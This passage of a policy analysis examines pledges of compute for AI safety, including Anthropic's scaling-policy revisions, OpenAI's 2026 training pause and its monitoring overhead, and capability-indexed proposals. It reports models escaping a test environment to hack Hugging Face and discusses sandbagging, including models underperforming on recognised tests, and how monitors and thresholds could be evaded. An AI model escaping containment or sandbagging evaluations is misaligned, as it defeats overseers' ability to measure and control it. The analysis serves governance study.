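OpenAI set no penalty for breaking the pledge. It also named nobody to verify it, so the public learned about the shortfall from current and former employees. Kahn reports that departing staff had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it, and the company later told the senators that it would not enforce most non-disparagement agreements. Still, for most of the pledge's first year, the people best placed to report a broken promise could have lost a lot of money by doing so.

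An outside auditor with access to the quarterly budgets could have determined how much compute the team received, but not whether that amount met the pledge, because OpenAI had not published a schedule or a definition of the work that counted toward it.

The lack of a penalty mattered most when managers were deciding on requests for compute. Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI", so every chip given to Superalignment was one that another team couldn't use. Refusing a request carried only the risk that someone might complain later. OpenAI did suffer resignations, bad press and a letter from five senators, but only after the managers had made their decisions, and none of this gave the team its compute.

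### How far the case counts against fixed percentages

The OpenAI case is good evidence against relying on a voluntary promise that nobody outside the company can check, but much weaker evidence against fixed-percentage pledges. OpenAI never promised a constant share of its growing compute, so the case does not test that kind of pledge. Managers could also have refused the team's requests just as easily under a different formula.

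If OpenAI had instead promised in 2023 to raise safety's share of compute once its models reached some level of capability, the same managers would still have set the quarterly budgets with no auditor. They would also have decided which tests to run and whether the models had reached that level, which would have made it easier to delay the increase. The increase might also have taken effect just when demand for chips from the new models was highest.

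Pledging a constant share of current compute, measured every quarter, would have prevented the arguments over the baseline and the schedule, but not the question of whether ChatGPT's content filters count as safety work. It would also have cost OpenAI many times more, which is one reason to doubt that the company would have offered it.

The percentage was badly specified, but it had one practical benefit. Kahn's sources could compare the team's budget with a public number, and the senators could ask about it. If OpenAI had promised only to invest heavily in safety, the team might have received the same chips and had a much harder time showing a shortfall.

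## Company safety frameworks triggered by capability thresholds

In September 2023, two months after OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to AI safety, Anthropic published a different kind of commitment, a Responsible Scaling Policy that listed the safeguards the company would need before it could train or release more dangerous models. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

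Company safety frameworks have the longest record of any capability-indexed commitments. They base safeguards and permission to proceed on what a model can do. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have tied a share of compute to its thresholds.

### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

The company first names a dangerous capability. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company then tests its models for that capability. Most of the tests are quick, but Anthropic has also supported a long trial in a real laboratory.

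In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. From then on, a model could trigger stronger safeguards if the company couldn't rule out that it was dangerous, even without proof that it was.

Finally, the company puts the matching safeguards in place. Anthropic calls the safeguards for its weapons threshold AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers, access controls for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

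Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection. A company under such a rule has to stop if its safeguards aren't ready, so to continue it must put in whatever resources they require. That could be a lot of compute or very little, and none of it has to go to research.

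### Resources without a number

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, does not reserve a share of compute for safety at any capability threshold. The closest provision requires one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy. Anthropic also promises to fund and complete ambitious security projects by the time its models can automate AI research, but does not specify an amount.

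The original policy contained one compute figure, a requirement that Anthropic use 1 percent of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability during a test. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the effort an adversary might make, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. Although the 1 percent was for testing rather than safety research, the same argument is likely to be raised against any proposal to write a percentage into a framework.

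Anthropic keeps its more concrete safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. The October 19, 2026 version lists dated goals for security, investigating misuse, monitoring the company's own AI development, and policy, but none of them reserves any compute. Anthropic had also just retired its goal of keeping its Claude models in line with their published constitution, while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. Retiring the goal was reasonable because the company had done much of what it required, but this left alignment research without a new dated target or a promised amount of compute. Williams and Freund had suggested that Anthropic guarantee minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, which would have been fairly inexpensive.

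The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a capability-indexed duty to provide compute. The code is voluntary and describes how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the people who manage systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, resources appropriate to that risk, explicitly including compute as well as staff and money.

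A signatory whose models become more dangerous should therefore provide more compute. But the Code sets no percentage, denominator or schedule, so two companies with equally dangerous models could provide very different amounts and both call their amount appropriate. They could also spend all of the compute on testing and monitoring and none on research.

### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold nobody could confirm

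Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model's weapons risk was low. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold.

When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of the policy the following February, it explained that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that after more than nine months and a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk.

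Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 favours precautionary triggers. If the company had waited for proof, it would have gone at least nine months without the safeguards, and perhaps much longer. It also found that it could run ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. If a share of compute committed to safety had used the same trigger, it would have risen in May 2025 and stayed higher while the evidence remained ambiguous. That seems acceptable because safety research is useful even if the danger arrives later than feared.

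Karnofsky also believes that the policy made Anthropic do things it otherwise wouldn't have done. Researchers prioritized better filters largely because of pressure from the policy. Getting the filters to work required help from many departments whose staff had other priorities, and the written requirement made that help easier to get.

He is less sure that the company put its effort in the right places. It concentrated its security work on a few measures against model theft, and he worries that it underinvested in the many small improvements that make a company harder to attack in general. A promise of compute for safety research would instead leave researchers free to choose the most useful projects, but it would not make anyone finish a particular safeguard.

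### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic expected its next level of safeguards to be far harder to reach. Staff generally understood it to require protecting models against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years they would build models that needed such protection. He saw no plausible way to have it ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models heavily enough to have a similar effect.

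On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better ones. Stronger measures, including security against most state-level attackers, are now recommendations that it will follow only under certain conditions.

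The policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety case. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make strong safety cases and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. If a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is probably the most likely case, Anthropic hasn't promised to wait. A later revision clarified that Anthropic can still choose to pause when it hasn't promised to.

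Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competition than in safety, and one company could not easily meet the higher requirements alone. If it stopped while others continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

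Karnofsky adds that he felt the old policy put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments, a reason that bears directly on any capability-indexed rule. Williams and Freund explain that admitting a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

Critics objected more to how Anthropic had described its old policy than to the new one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises others had relied on, and so made future cooperation between AI companies and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding, and that some had cited it to defend working there. But Habryka also thought the old policy was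 unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

Anthropic can answer that its promise was never unconditional. The 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. But that second exception was for responding to a rival, whereas under the new policy, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic could be the first to reach a threshold and still go ahead.

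Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's rewritten safety framework but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains every three to six months how dangerous it thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally. Still, they note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

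That assessment of the new policy seems fair, but it also weakens the case for voluntary triggers in general. The pause was the most burdensome consequence in the framework, and Anthropic removed it before having to carry it out.

### OpenAI's August 2026 pause

OpenAI did briefly stop some of its training. In July 2026, models that it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Then, on August 7, OpenAI found that Astra, a separate, then-unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reported that OpenAI could not rule this out. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it, too, could not rule out that its model had reached a threshold.

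OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it tightened security and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after that. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

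A capability finding led to stricter conditions within days, and OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Still, it would be too generous to call this a framework working as designed. A break-in at another company had already forced OpenAI to act, and OpenAI described the pause as time it wanted to take to meet its standards, without citing any rule that required it. Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

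The pause also freed some chips, but OpenAI did not say how it used them. It gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to its new secure systems, and used some smaller runs to test its safeguards. It promised to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research, without naming a share. A company with no rule for reallocating compute from a paused run can give all of it to other capability research.

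### What the 20 percent pays for

The clearest increase in safety compute after the Astra finding was in monitoring. OpenAI estimates the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though it varies considerably between workloads. The 20% is therefore a share of the compute that models use to produce output in the monitored work, not of OpenAI's total compute or its research compute.

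The monitor first uses detectors to examine a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, the model produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or unauthorised access. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

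OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol, another of its models, uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. After August 7, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 30 of them for inference that it must monitor. If monitoring takes 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers, it uses another 6 units, or 6 percent of the company's total. If a worrying test result extends the requirement to 20 more units of inference, monitoring rises to 10 units because the same 20 percent rate applies to more of the company's work.

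This is a practical way to index safety compute to capability. Each additional monitored run adds its own safety compute, so nobody has to negotiate a new budget. It also avoids the problem with OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which shrank relative to the company's compute as that compute grew. According to Constantin, OpenAI will not charge customers for the overhead, so the company has a reason to keep it low.

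But monitoring is a poor substitute for safety research. Research into why models misbehave can make the next model safer too, whereas the company has to pay for monitoring every time it runs a model. Monitoring also allows capability research to resume, so monitoring and capability research can both grow while safety research gets nothing.

A commitment should therefore count the two separately. If both counted towards a single 20 percent target, a company could meet much of it by monitoring its own capability experiments. It would also have less reason to make its monitor more efficient, because a monitor that did the same job with a 5 percent overhead would lower the company's safety share.

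### Who gets to move the threshold

Under these frameworks, the developer sets the threshold, decides whether a model has reached it, and can change the threshold as the model approaches it. A developer could also make a model underperform on the tests, but changing the threshold is simpler and requires no deception. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on most risk assessments. They also propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission.

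Anthropic's threshold for models that can do AI research has changed often:

| Date | Definition or change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: a model can fully automate entry-level research work, or can dramatically accelerate progress |
| February 2026 | One level: a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
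| April 2026 | The doubling refers to AI capabilities overall, not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Steady overall progress does not count, even if it would be much slower without AI's help |

Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The rewrite removed that threshold and kept only something close to the higher one. However, Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6.

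The July clarification matters because AI could speed up progress substantially without the model crossing the threshold. Anthropic's example of ordinary progress is a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled if that happens in one year. But suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI brings it back up to ninefold. AI has then fit two years of the slower progress into one, since 3 × 3 = 9, but the overall pace is still the ordinary one, so the model has not crossed the threshold by this test.

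Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and it considers steady progress weak evidence of one. That reasoning is defensible, but the threshold would be a bad trigger for committing a share of compute to safety. In the example, AI already accounts for half the progress, yet researchers who want to check its work would still be waiting for more compute.

Anthropic similarly narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, shortly before activating the ASL-3 safeguards, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the filters, not from an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether Anthropic changed the standard for this reason or looked for a reason to change it before the deadline.

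The usual defence is that the early thresholds were guesses. Anthropic points out that language models were essentially chat programs when it wrote its first policy, and that they can now use computers and carry out long tasks. Some guesses were clearly wrong. The 2023 policy would have required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic later decided that the specified level of ability did not justify ASL-3 safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. Karnofsky always regarded the first policy as a draft to improve, and argues that rigid promises can commit a company to work that does little for safety.

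In May 2026 Anthropic loosened one part of its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons and tightened another. A model now meets the threshold only if it can replace a scarce, world-leading specialist, whereas previously it only had to provide significant help. But the threshold now covers weapons that could do damage comparable to that of COVID-19, not just those that could do far more.

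This is a convincing case for revising thresholds, but a much weaker one for letting the developer control the revisions. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, but most of the evidence they would need is inside the company. A third party reviews roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if the Trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they cannot stop a model or block a change to a threshold. An independent body could approve changes instead, or a company could agree that a new definition will not apply to any model already close to meeting the old one.

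A threshold that raises safety's share of compute should put less pressure on the developer than one that requires a pause, because capability research can continue, but the pressure would still be considerable. In the earlier example, where the share rises from 10 to 25 percent, a developer with 800 units of compute could avoid giving safety research another 120 units by raising the threshold so high that its models don't meet it. If the share started at 20 percent, raising the threshold would avoid an increase of only 40 units, and safety research would still have 160.

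## Two 2026 proposals to raise safety's share at a capability threshold

Company safety frameworks use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. Two proposals from 2026 would use them to allocate a developer's resources. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the US government to plan for moving compute and staff out of dangerous kinds of automated AI research, but it doesn't specify how much. A post on the forum LessWrong asks companies to give 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time their models reach a certain score, though its grounds for that figure are rather thin.

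### The Institute for Progress proposal

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. The letter left open what pacing would involve. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) proposed a definition of pacing on August 6 in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They worry that automated AI research could produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can build defences, weaken human oversight, and concentrate power in one company. Automated AI research here means any use of AI to speed up AI research, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run.

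Under their definition, somebody first specifies which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them. A company that passes a threshold gets incentives to move resources from those activities into either spreading the benefits of existing AI or doing research that makes further automation safer. Spreading the benefits means running models for more customers and developing new applications. The research includes making models safer and helping society withstand attacks.

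This would slow the risky research, but it would not guarantee any compute for safety research. A company could meet the definition by moving a fifth of its compute from automated research to paying customers, leaving safety's share unchanged. Most companies would probably prefer that to giving the compute to safety research.

The Institute for Progress recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main centre for testing AI, write guidelines covering thresholds, if-then commitments and the right balance between capability research and safety techniques. Passing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of moving resources. The institute explicitly does not ask companies or the government to commit to following the guidelines, and sees the planning exercise as their main value.

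The institute's caution reflects the evidence it had. AI systems were getting better at AI research tasks, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup in overall progress. Thresholds are attractive in that situation because people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. Someone who doubts that automation will speed up progress can agree to the rule because they don't expect it to take effect.

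But its tools for persuading companies look weak. The institute wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and the power to sign contracts with AI companies, for instance to subsidise compute for their alignment teams. Even if CAISI spent the whole $84 million on subsidies, they would equal less than 2 percent of the $5 billion Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone spent on research compute in 2024.

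### 25 percent by a score of 205

The LessWrong post, which ptd published on November 19, 2026, contains the plainest version of the idea. ptd argues that companies should commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time they reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more as capabilities rise further. If companies won't commit, ptd wants governments to press them to. The post had a score of 4 and one comment.

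According to ptd, nuclear plants often spend 20 to 30 percent of capital costs on safety, as a lower bound, and the 25 percent is the midpoint of that range. The 205 comes from comparing an AI incident with Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, which did about $700 billion in damage. For the AI incident, ptd picks a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time was GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 169. Finally, ptd assumes danger doubles with every 5 ECI points.

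The increase from 169 to 205 is 36 points, or 7.2 doublings, which is a factor of about 147. Multiplying the hack's cost by 147 gives between $440 billion and $880 billion, a range that includes Chernobyl's $700 billion. On these assumptions, the worst AI attack at a score of about 205 would do as much damage as the worst nuclear accident.

ptd calls the doubling assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate" and the demand obviously insufficient. A score of 205 is just below 210, the score at which the AI Futures Project forecasts an AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. ptd notes that stricter plans would often limit research to under 20 percent of compute. In an example from Dean and Larsen, pacing cuts capability research from 66 percent of compute to 20. ptd's demand of 25 percent for safety would leave room for far more capability research than that. The hope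 is that companies might agree to it and that it would set a precedent for a more sophisticated pause later.

Still, the number would matter if anyone adopted it, and the premises vary a lot in quality.

The nuclear comparison only weakly supports 25 percent, since a share of construction costs differs from a share of chip-hours. It arguably also supports a different schedule. A nuclear plant's builder pays for the containment and emergency cooling before the plant produces any power, whereas ptd's rule would let a company wait to commit the full share until its models could do Chernobyl-sized damage.

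The damage figures are shaky too. Much of what the victims of the Binance hack lost went to the thieves, whereas Chernobyl destroyed things. The calculation also pairs the hack with the strongest public model of the time, though the attackers may have used a different one. But because danger doubles every 5 points, getting the cost of the hack wrong by a factor of two moves the threshold by only 5 points. A cost of $3 billion gives a threshold of about 208, and $6 billion gives about 203.

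The doubling assumption matters much more. It combines two claims, that a 5-point gain doubles a model's "time horizon" and that doubling the time horizon doubles the danger. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines the time horizon as the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured in the hours a human would need. Epoch AI supports only the first claim, and only for the period around the index's launch, when 5 points "appeared to roughly correspond" to one doubling. ptd acknowledges that the relationship "used to" hold.

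There is little reason to believe the second claim. Kwa points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that doubling the time horizon does not even double the degree of automation, partly because some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. The index tracks danger even less closely, because danger depends on who uses the model, what defences exist and whether the model obeys, and the index measures none of these.

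The table shows what happens to the threshold if the hack cost $4.5 billion and danger doubles at other rates.

| ECI points per doubling of danger | Danger at 205, compared with 169 | Score at which damage reaches $700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 times | 198 |
| 5 | 147 times | 205 |
| 7 | 35 times | 220 |
| 10 | 12 times | 242 |

Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, going from 198 to 242 would take more than three years. Nobody knows which row is right, or whether danger grows this smoothly.

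Even the starting score is uncertain. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points, not 169. Starting from 166, the same rule makes a score of 205 about 223 times as dangerous, not 147 times. The general index may also be the wrong one for an argument about hacking, since Epoch AI publishes a separate score for cyber abilities, based partly on tests that the general index leaves out.

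None of this makes a threshold of 205 too high or too low. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that no score corresponds to human-level AI. A high score also does not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

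However, the timing of ptd's threshold of 205 looks late. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise from 169 to 205 in a little over two and a half years, around the middle of 2029. According to Fist and colleagues, OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, when the same trend would put the best score at about 188. The Institute for Progress's proposed threshold, which is based on what AI does inside the company, could apply more than a year before ptd's.

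### A step or a ramp

ptd's "by 205" could mean a sudden increase at 205 or a gradual one that finishes there. The choice makes a large difference to the incentive to cheat. Suppose, for illustration, that a company gives safety 5 percent of its compute at a score of 169 and must reach 25 percent at 205. Under a step, the share stays at 5 percent until the score reaches 205. Under a ramp, it rises evenly:

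safety share = 5 + 20 × (score − 169) / 36

| Score | Share under the step | Share under the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 169 | 5% | 5% |
| 180 | 5% | 11.1% |
| 190 | 5% | 16.7% |
| 200 | 5% | 22.2% |
| 204 | 5% | 24.4% |
| 205 | 25% | 25% |

Under the ramp, each ECI point raises safety's share by about 0.56 percentage points. If a company's model should score 205 but scores 200, the company avoids the entire 20-percentage-point increase under the step, but only about 2.8 percentage points under the ramp.

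An error of 5 points would also be hard to prove. Epoch AI's 90 percent uncertainty range for Claude Fable 5, for example, is more than 6 points wide, from 159.3 to 165.8. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a change that gives the index better-justified uncertainty estimates, which would help a regulator know how much doubt to allow for. A cautious rule could use the top of the range, which would add about 3 points to Fable 5's score and, on the ramp, less than 2 percentage points to the company's safety share.

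But the ramp's advantage is smaller than the comparison at 205 suggests. A company that always understates its score by 5 points delays the whole schedule by 5 points, which is about four months at the current pace. If its compute is constant, it avoids the same total under both rules, either 20 percentage points for four months under the step or 2.8 points for most of three years under the ramp. If its compute is growing, it gains less from understating under the ramp, because more of the cheating happens while the company is smaller. With compute doubling every year, it avoids a bit less than half as many chip-hours under the ramp as under the step.

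The better argument for the ramp is that cheating takes longer. The company has to mislead the auditors about model after model for years, while more employees learn about it and each misleading result brings only a small reward. Under the step, it needs only one misleading result, at a time it can predict.

Under the ramp, every new model changes the company's obligation, and a safety team can't plan well around a budget that moves with each test. Since Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new data come in, the required share could also fall without any change in the models. A rule could prevent that by never letting the share go down. It could also use several small steps, such as 4 percentage points for every 7.2 points of ECI. Understating a score by 5 points would then lower the required share by at most 4 percentage points, and the company would know its budget until the next step.

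### How a developer could keep its score down

A developer that controls its own threshold can change it, as Anthropic has done several times with its threshold for AI research. If someone else controls the threshold, the developer has to influence the score instead to avoid reaching it.

A developer could lower its score through its choice of tests. Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, so emphasising software tests would make it look less capable. Epoch AI requires only four benchmark results for a score. It also runs its own tests and collects independent results, because developers might publish only their best ones. This would also help if developers began to publish only their worst. For a binding rule, an outside body should choose the tests in advance and run them itself. It could also use the highest of several scores in risky fields such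 as hacking and AI research, so that a weakness elsewhere would not lower the result.

A company could delay the obligation simply by testing late. Testing its best model three months after finishing it would delay the obligation by three months, during which the frontier typically moves 3.5 points. Fixed test dates, including some during training, would limit the delay. A regulator could also treat any untested model as having crossed the threshold, which would give the company a reason to test promptly.

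Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to deal with. A developer could train its model to fail on questions that look like test questions, or test it with weaker tools than its own researchers use. The model might also underperform without the company intending it, if it recognised the test and had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Independent testing doesn't solve this, because an outside tester would have the same model. The AI Futures Project suggests training the model further on the tested tasks, which is more promising because hidden ability should return much faster than new ability develops.

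The market provides some protection against sandbagging on models that are for sale. Developers want customers to see high scores, and a model that failed public tests but worked very well for customers would attract suspicion. Sandbagging is therefore probably most tempting with models a company keeps for itself.

A company can also stop at 204. If it does, that is hardly cheating, because the rule has slowed the development of more dangerous models. The problem is a company that keeps building more dangerous models in ways the index misses, for example by training a specialist model that is excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else. A ramp makes stopping just below 205 less rewarding, but only separate scores for risky abilities would properly address the specialist model.

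The largest gap in a rule based on public scores is probably that it would not cover unreleased models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI suspected that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, but such a rule would not have applied yet. Companies can calculate scores themselves, but outsiders may struggle to use them. Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

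The Institute for Progress wants companies to voluntarily publish the differences in capability between their public and internal models. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators should be able to test an internal model if they know it exists and don't have to wait for permission. A commitment would have to cover every model the company uses, including any it doesn't intend to release.

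### The delay between the threshold and the research

Suppose all testing is done honestly and a company reaches 205. Under the step, its safety team's share of compute should immediately become five times as large, but the company would need much longer than a day to use the larger share well.

Stopping other work is easier than starting safety research on the freed chips. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August 2026, as Constantin reported. But before researchers can run large safety experiments, they have to design them, write the code and test small versions. Capability researchers who move to safety need supervision and time to learn the new problems. If the compute was serving customers, the company may have contracts to honour, and some of the chips may be better suited to running models than training them.

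A company could plausibly take six months to reorganise, and at the current pace ECI rises 7 points in that time. A company that started at 205 would finish at about 212, past the 210 that the AI Futures Project's model associates with AI better than top experts. Under the ramp, a company that always ran six months behind would be short by about 4 percentage points of compute, which is much better than being short by up to 20 at the most dangerous time.

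The trigger should come before the full share is due, with a margin for faster progress. If the company needs six months, the full share is due at 205, and capabilities rise by a steady 14 points a year, the trigger should be at 198. But the Institute for Progress warns that automated research could make capabilities accelerate quickly and with little warning. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, capabilities would rise 14 points in the same six months, and a trigger at 198 would be too late. An indexed commitment is meant for this kind of acceleration, so it would be risky to leave no margin for it.

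Companies can shorten the delay by preparing. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI's guidelines to include plans for reallocating researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. A useful plan would name which projects would stop, which staff would move and which experiments would get the chips. Companies could also rehearse the plan by moving a few percent of their compute to safety work for a month to find out what goes wrong.

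Slower progress would help too. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls for companies to slow capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. At 7 points a year, capability would rise only 3.5 points during a six-month delay. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies begin pacing as soon as possible, which avoids waiting for a trigger.

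A company can also run a substantial safety programme before it reaches any threshold, as it would under the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum share for published safety research. A company that already gives safety 15 percent of its compute can reach 25 percent by expanding its existing teams' share by two thirds, while one starting from 5 percent would have to create most of its programme after the danger has arrived.

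## The AI Futures Project's minimum share for published safety research

Enforcing a safety share requires deciding which work counts as safety research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed avoiding most of those decisions by requiring companies to publish the code and results of whatever they count. The group is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI development goes badly. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group worked out the proposal in about a week, after employees of frontier companies signed the July letter on pacing, and calls it tentative.

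### The floors

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a US company that develops frontier models would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute for external inference and at least 25 percent for published safety research. This would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. The company could also meet the safety research minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits. The AI Futures Project offers these numbers as examples, and says that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, inspired the safety research minimum.

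Under the proposal, the company in Dean and Larsen's example would have to raise safety research's share of its compute from 4 percent to 25 percent and its customers' share from 19 percent to 70 percent. Customers would get more than twice as much of the freed compute as safety research, so most of the slowdown in AI development would come from the customers' minimum. The group wants both minimums so that companies can keep earning revenue while safety research grows.

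A company could get around the minimum share of compute for customers by having an outside firm generate training data with its models and then buying that data. The compute would be counted as customer service even though it was used for capability work. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customers' data, and would have auditors check.

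The government would also measure the capabilities of each company's models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the floors in response. This indexing is looser than ptd's demand for 25 percent by a score of 205, because the AI Futures Project gives no scores or formula. The government could respond to surprises that a formula would miss, but companies would find it hard to predict their future floors.

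### Publication as a test

Suppose a company spends $10 million of compute on a technique that makes training more efficient. If the company keeps the technique secret, it earns $30 million of extra profit, for a net gain of $20 million. If it has to publish the technique, rivals can use it too, and the extra profit might fall to $5 million, for a net loss of $5 million. The company would do better to save such work for the 5 percent that it can keep secret. A regulator who relies on this incentive only has to check whether the company has published each experiment, not judge whether the experiment is really about safety.

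However, this incentive is weaker than it looks, because under a floor the company can't save the $10 million by dropping the project. It has to spend the compute on something it publishes, and a capability project that earns $5 million still leaves it better off than a safety project that earns nothing. The temptation to meet the floor with capability research is probably greatest when rivals can't use the findings well, such as improvements that only help a company with a huge number of chips. A company behind the frontier also has fewer secrets to lose.

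Publication still helps in these cases, because outsiders would notice if a company's "safety" output consisted mostly of training tricks. They could do less about large, dull experiments run to fill the quota. A company might also avoid studies that could embarrass it. The group concedes in *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to its international proposals, that full openness could encourage "safety theater", since a company couldn't hide the results of tests for misbehaviour. Donating the compute to nonprofits would reduce both problems, because the people choosing the experiments would have no product to protect.

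The main drawback of publication is that safety research may become less relevant. Researchers learn the most about a company's production system by experimenting on it directly, but publishing the code would give rivals the company's algorithms. Researchers might use older or simpler code instead, and their results might not apply to the production system.

### Starting at 5 percent

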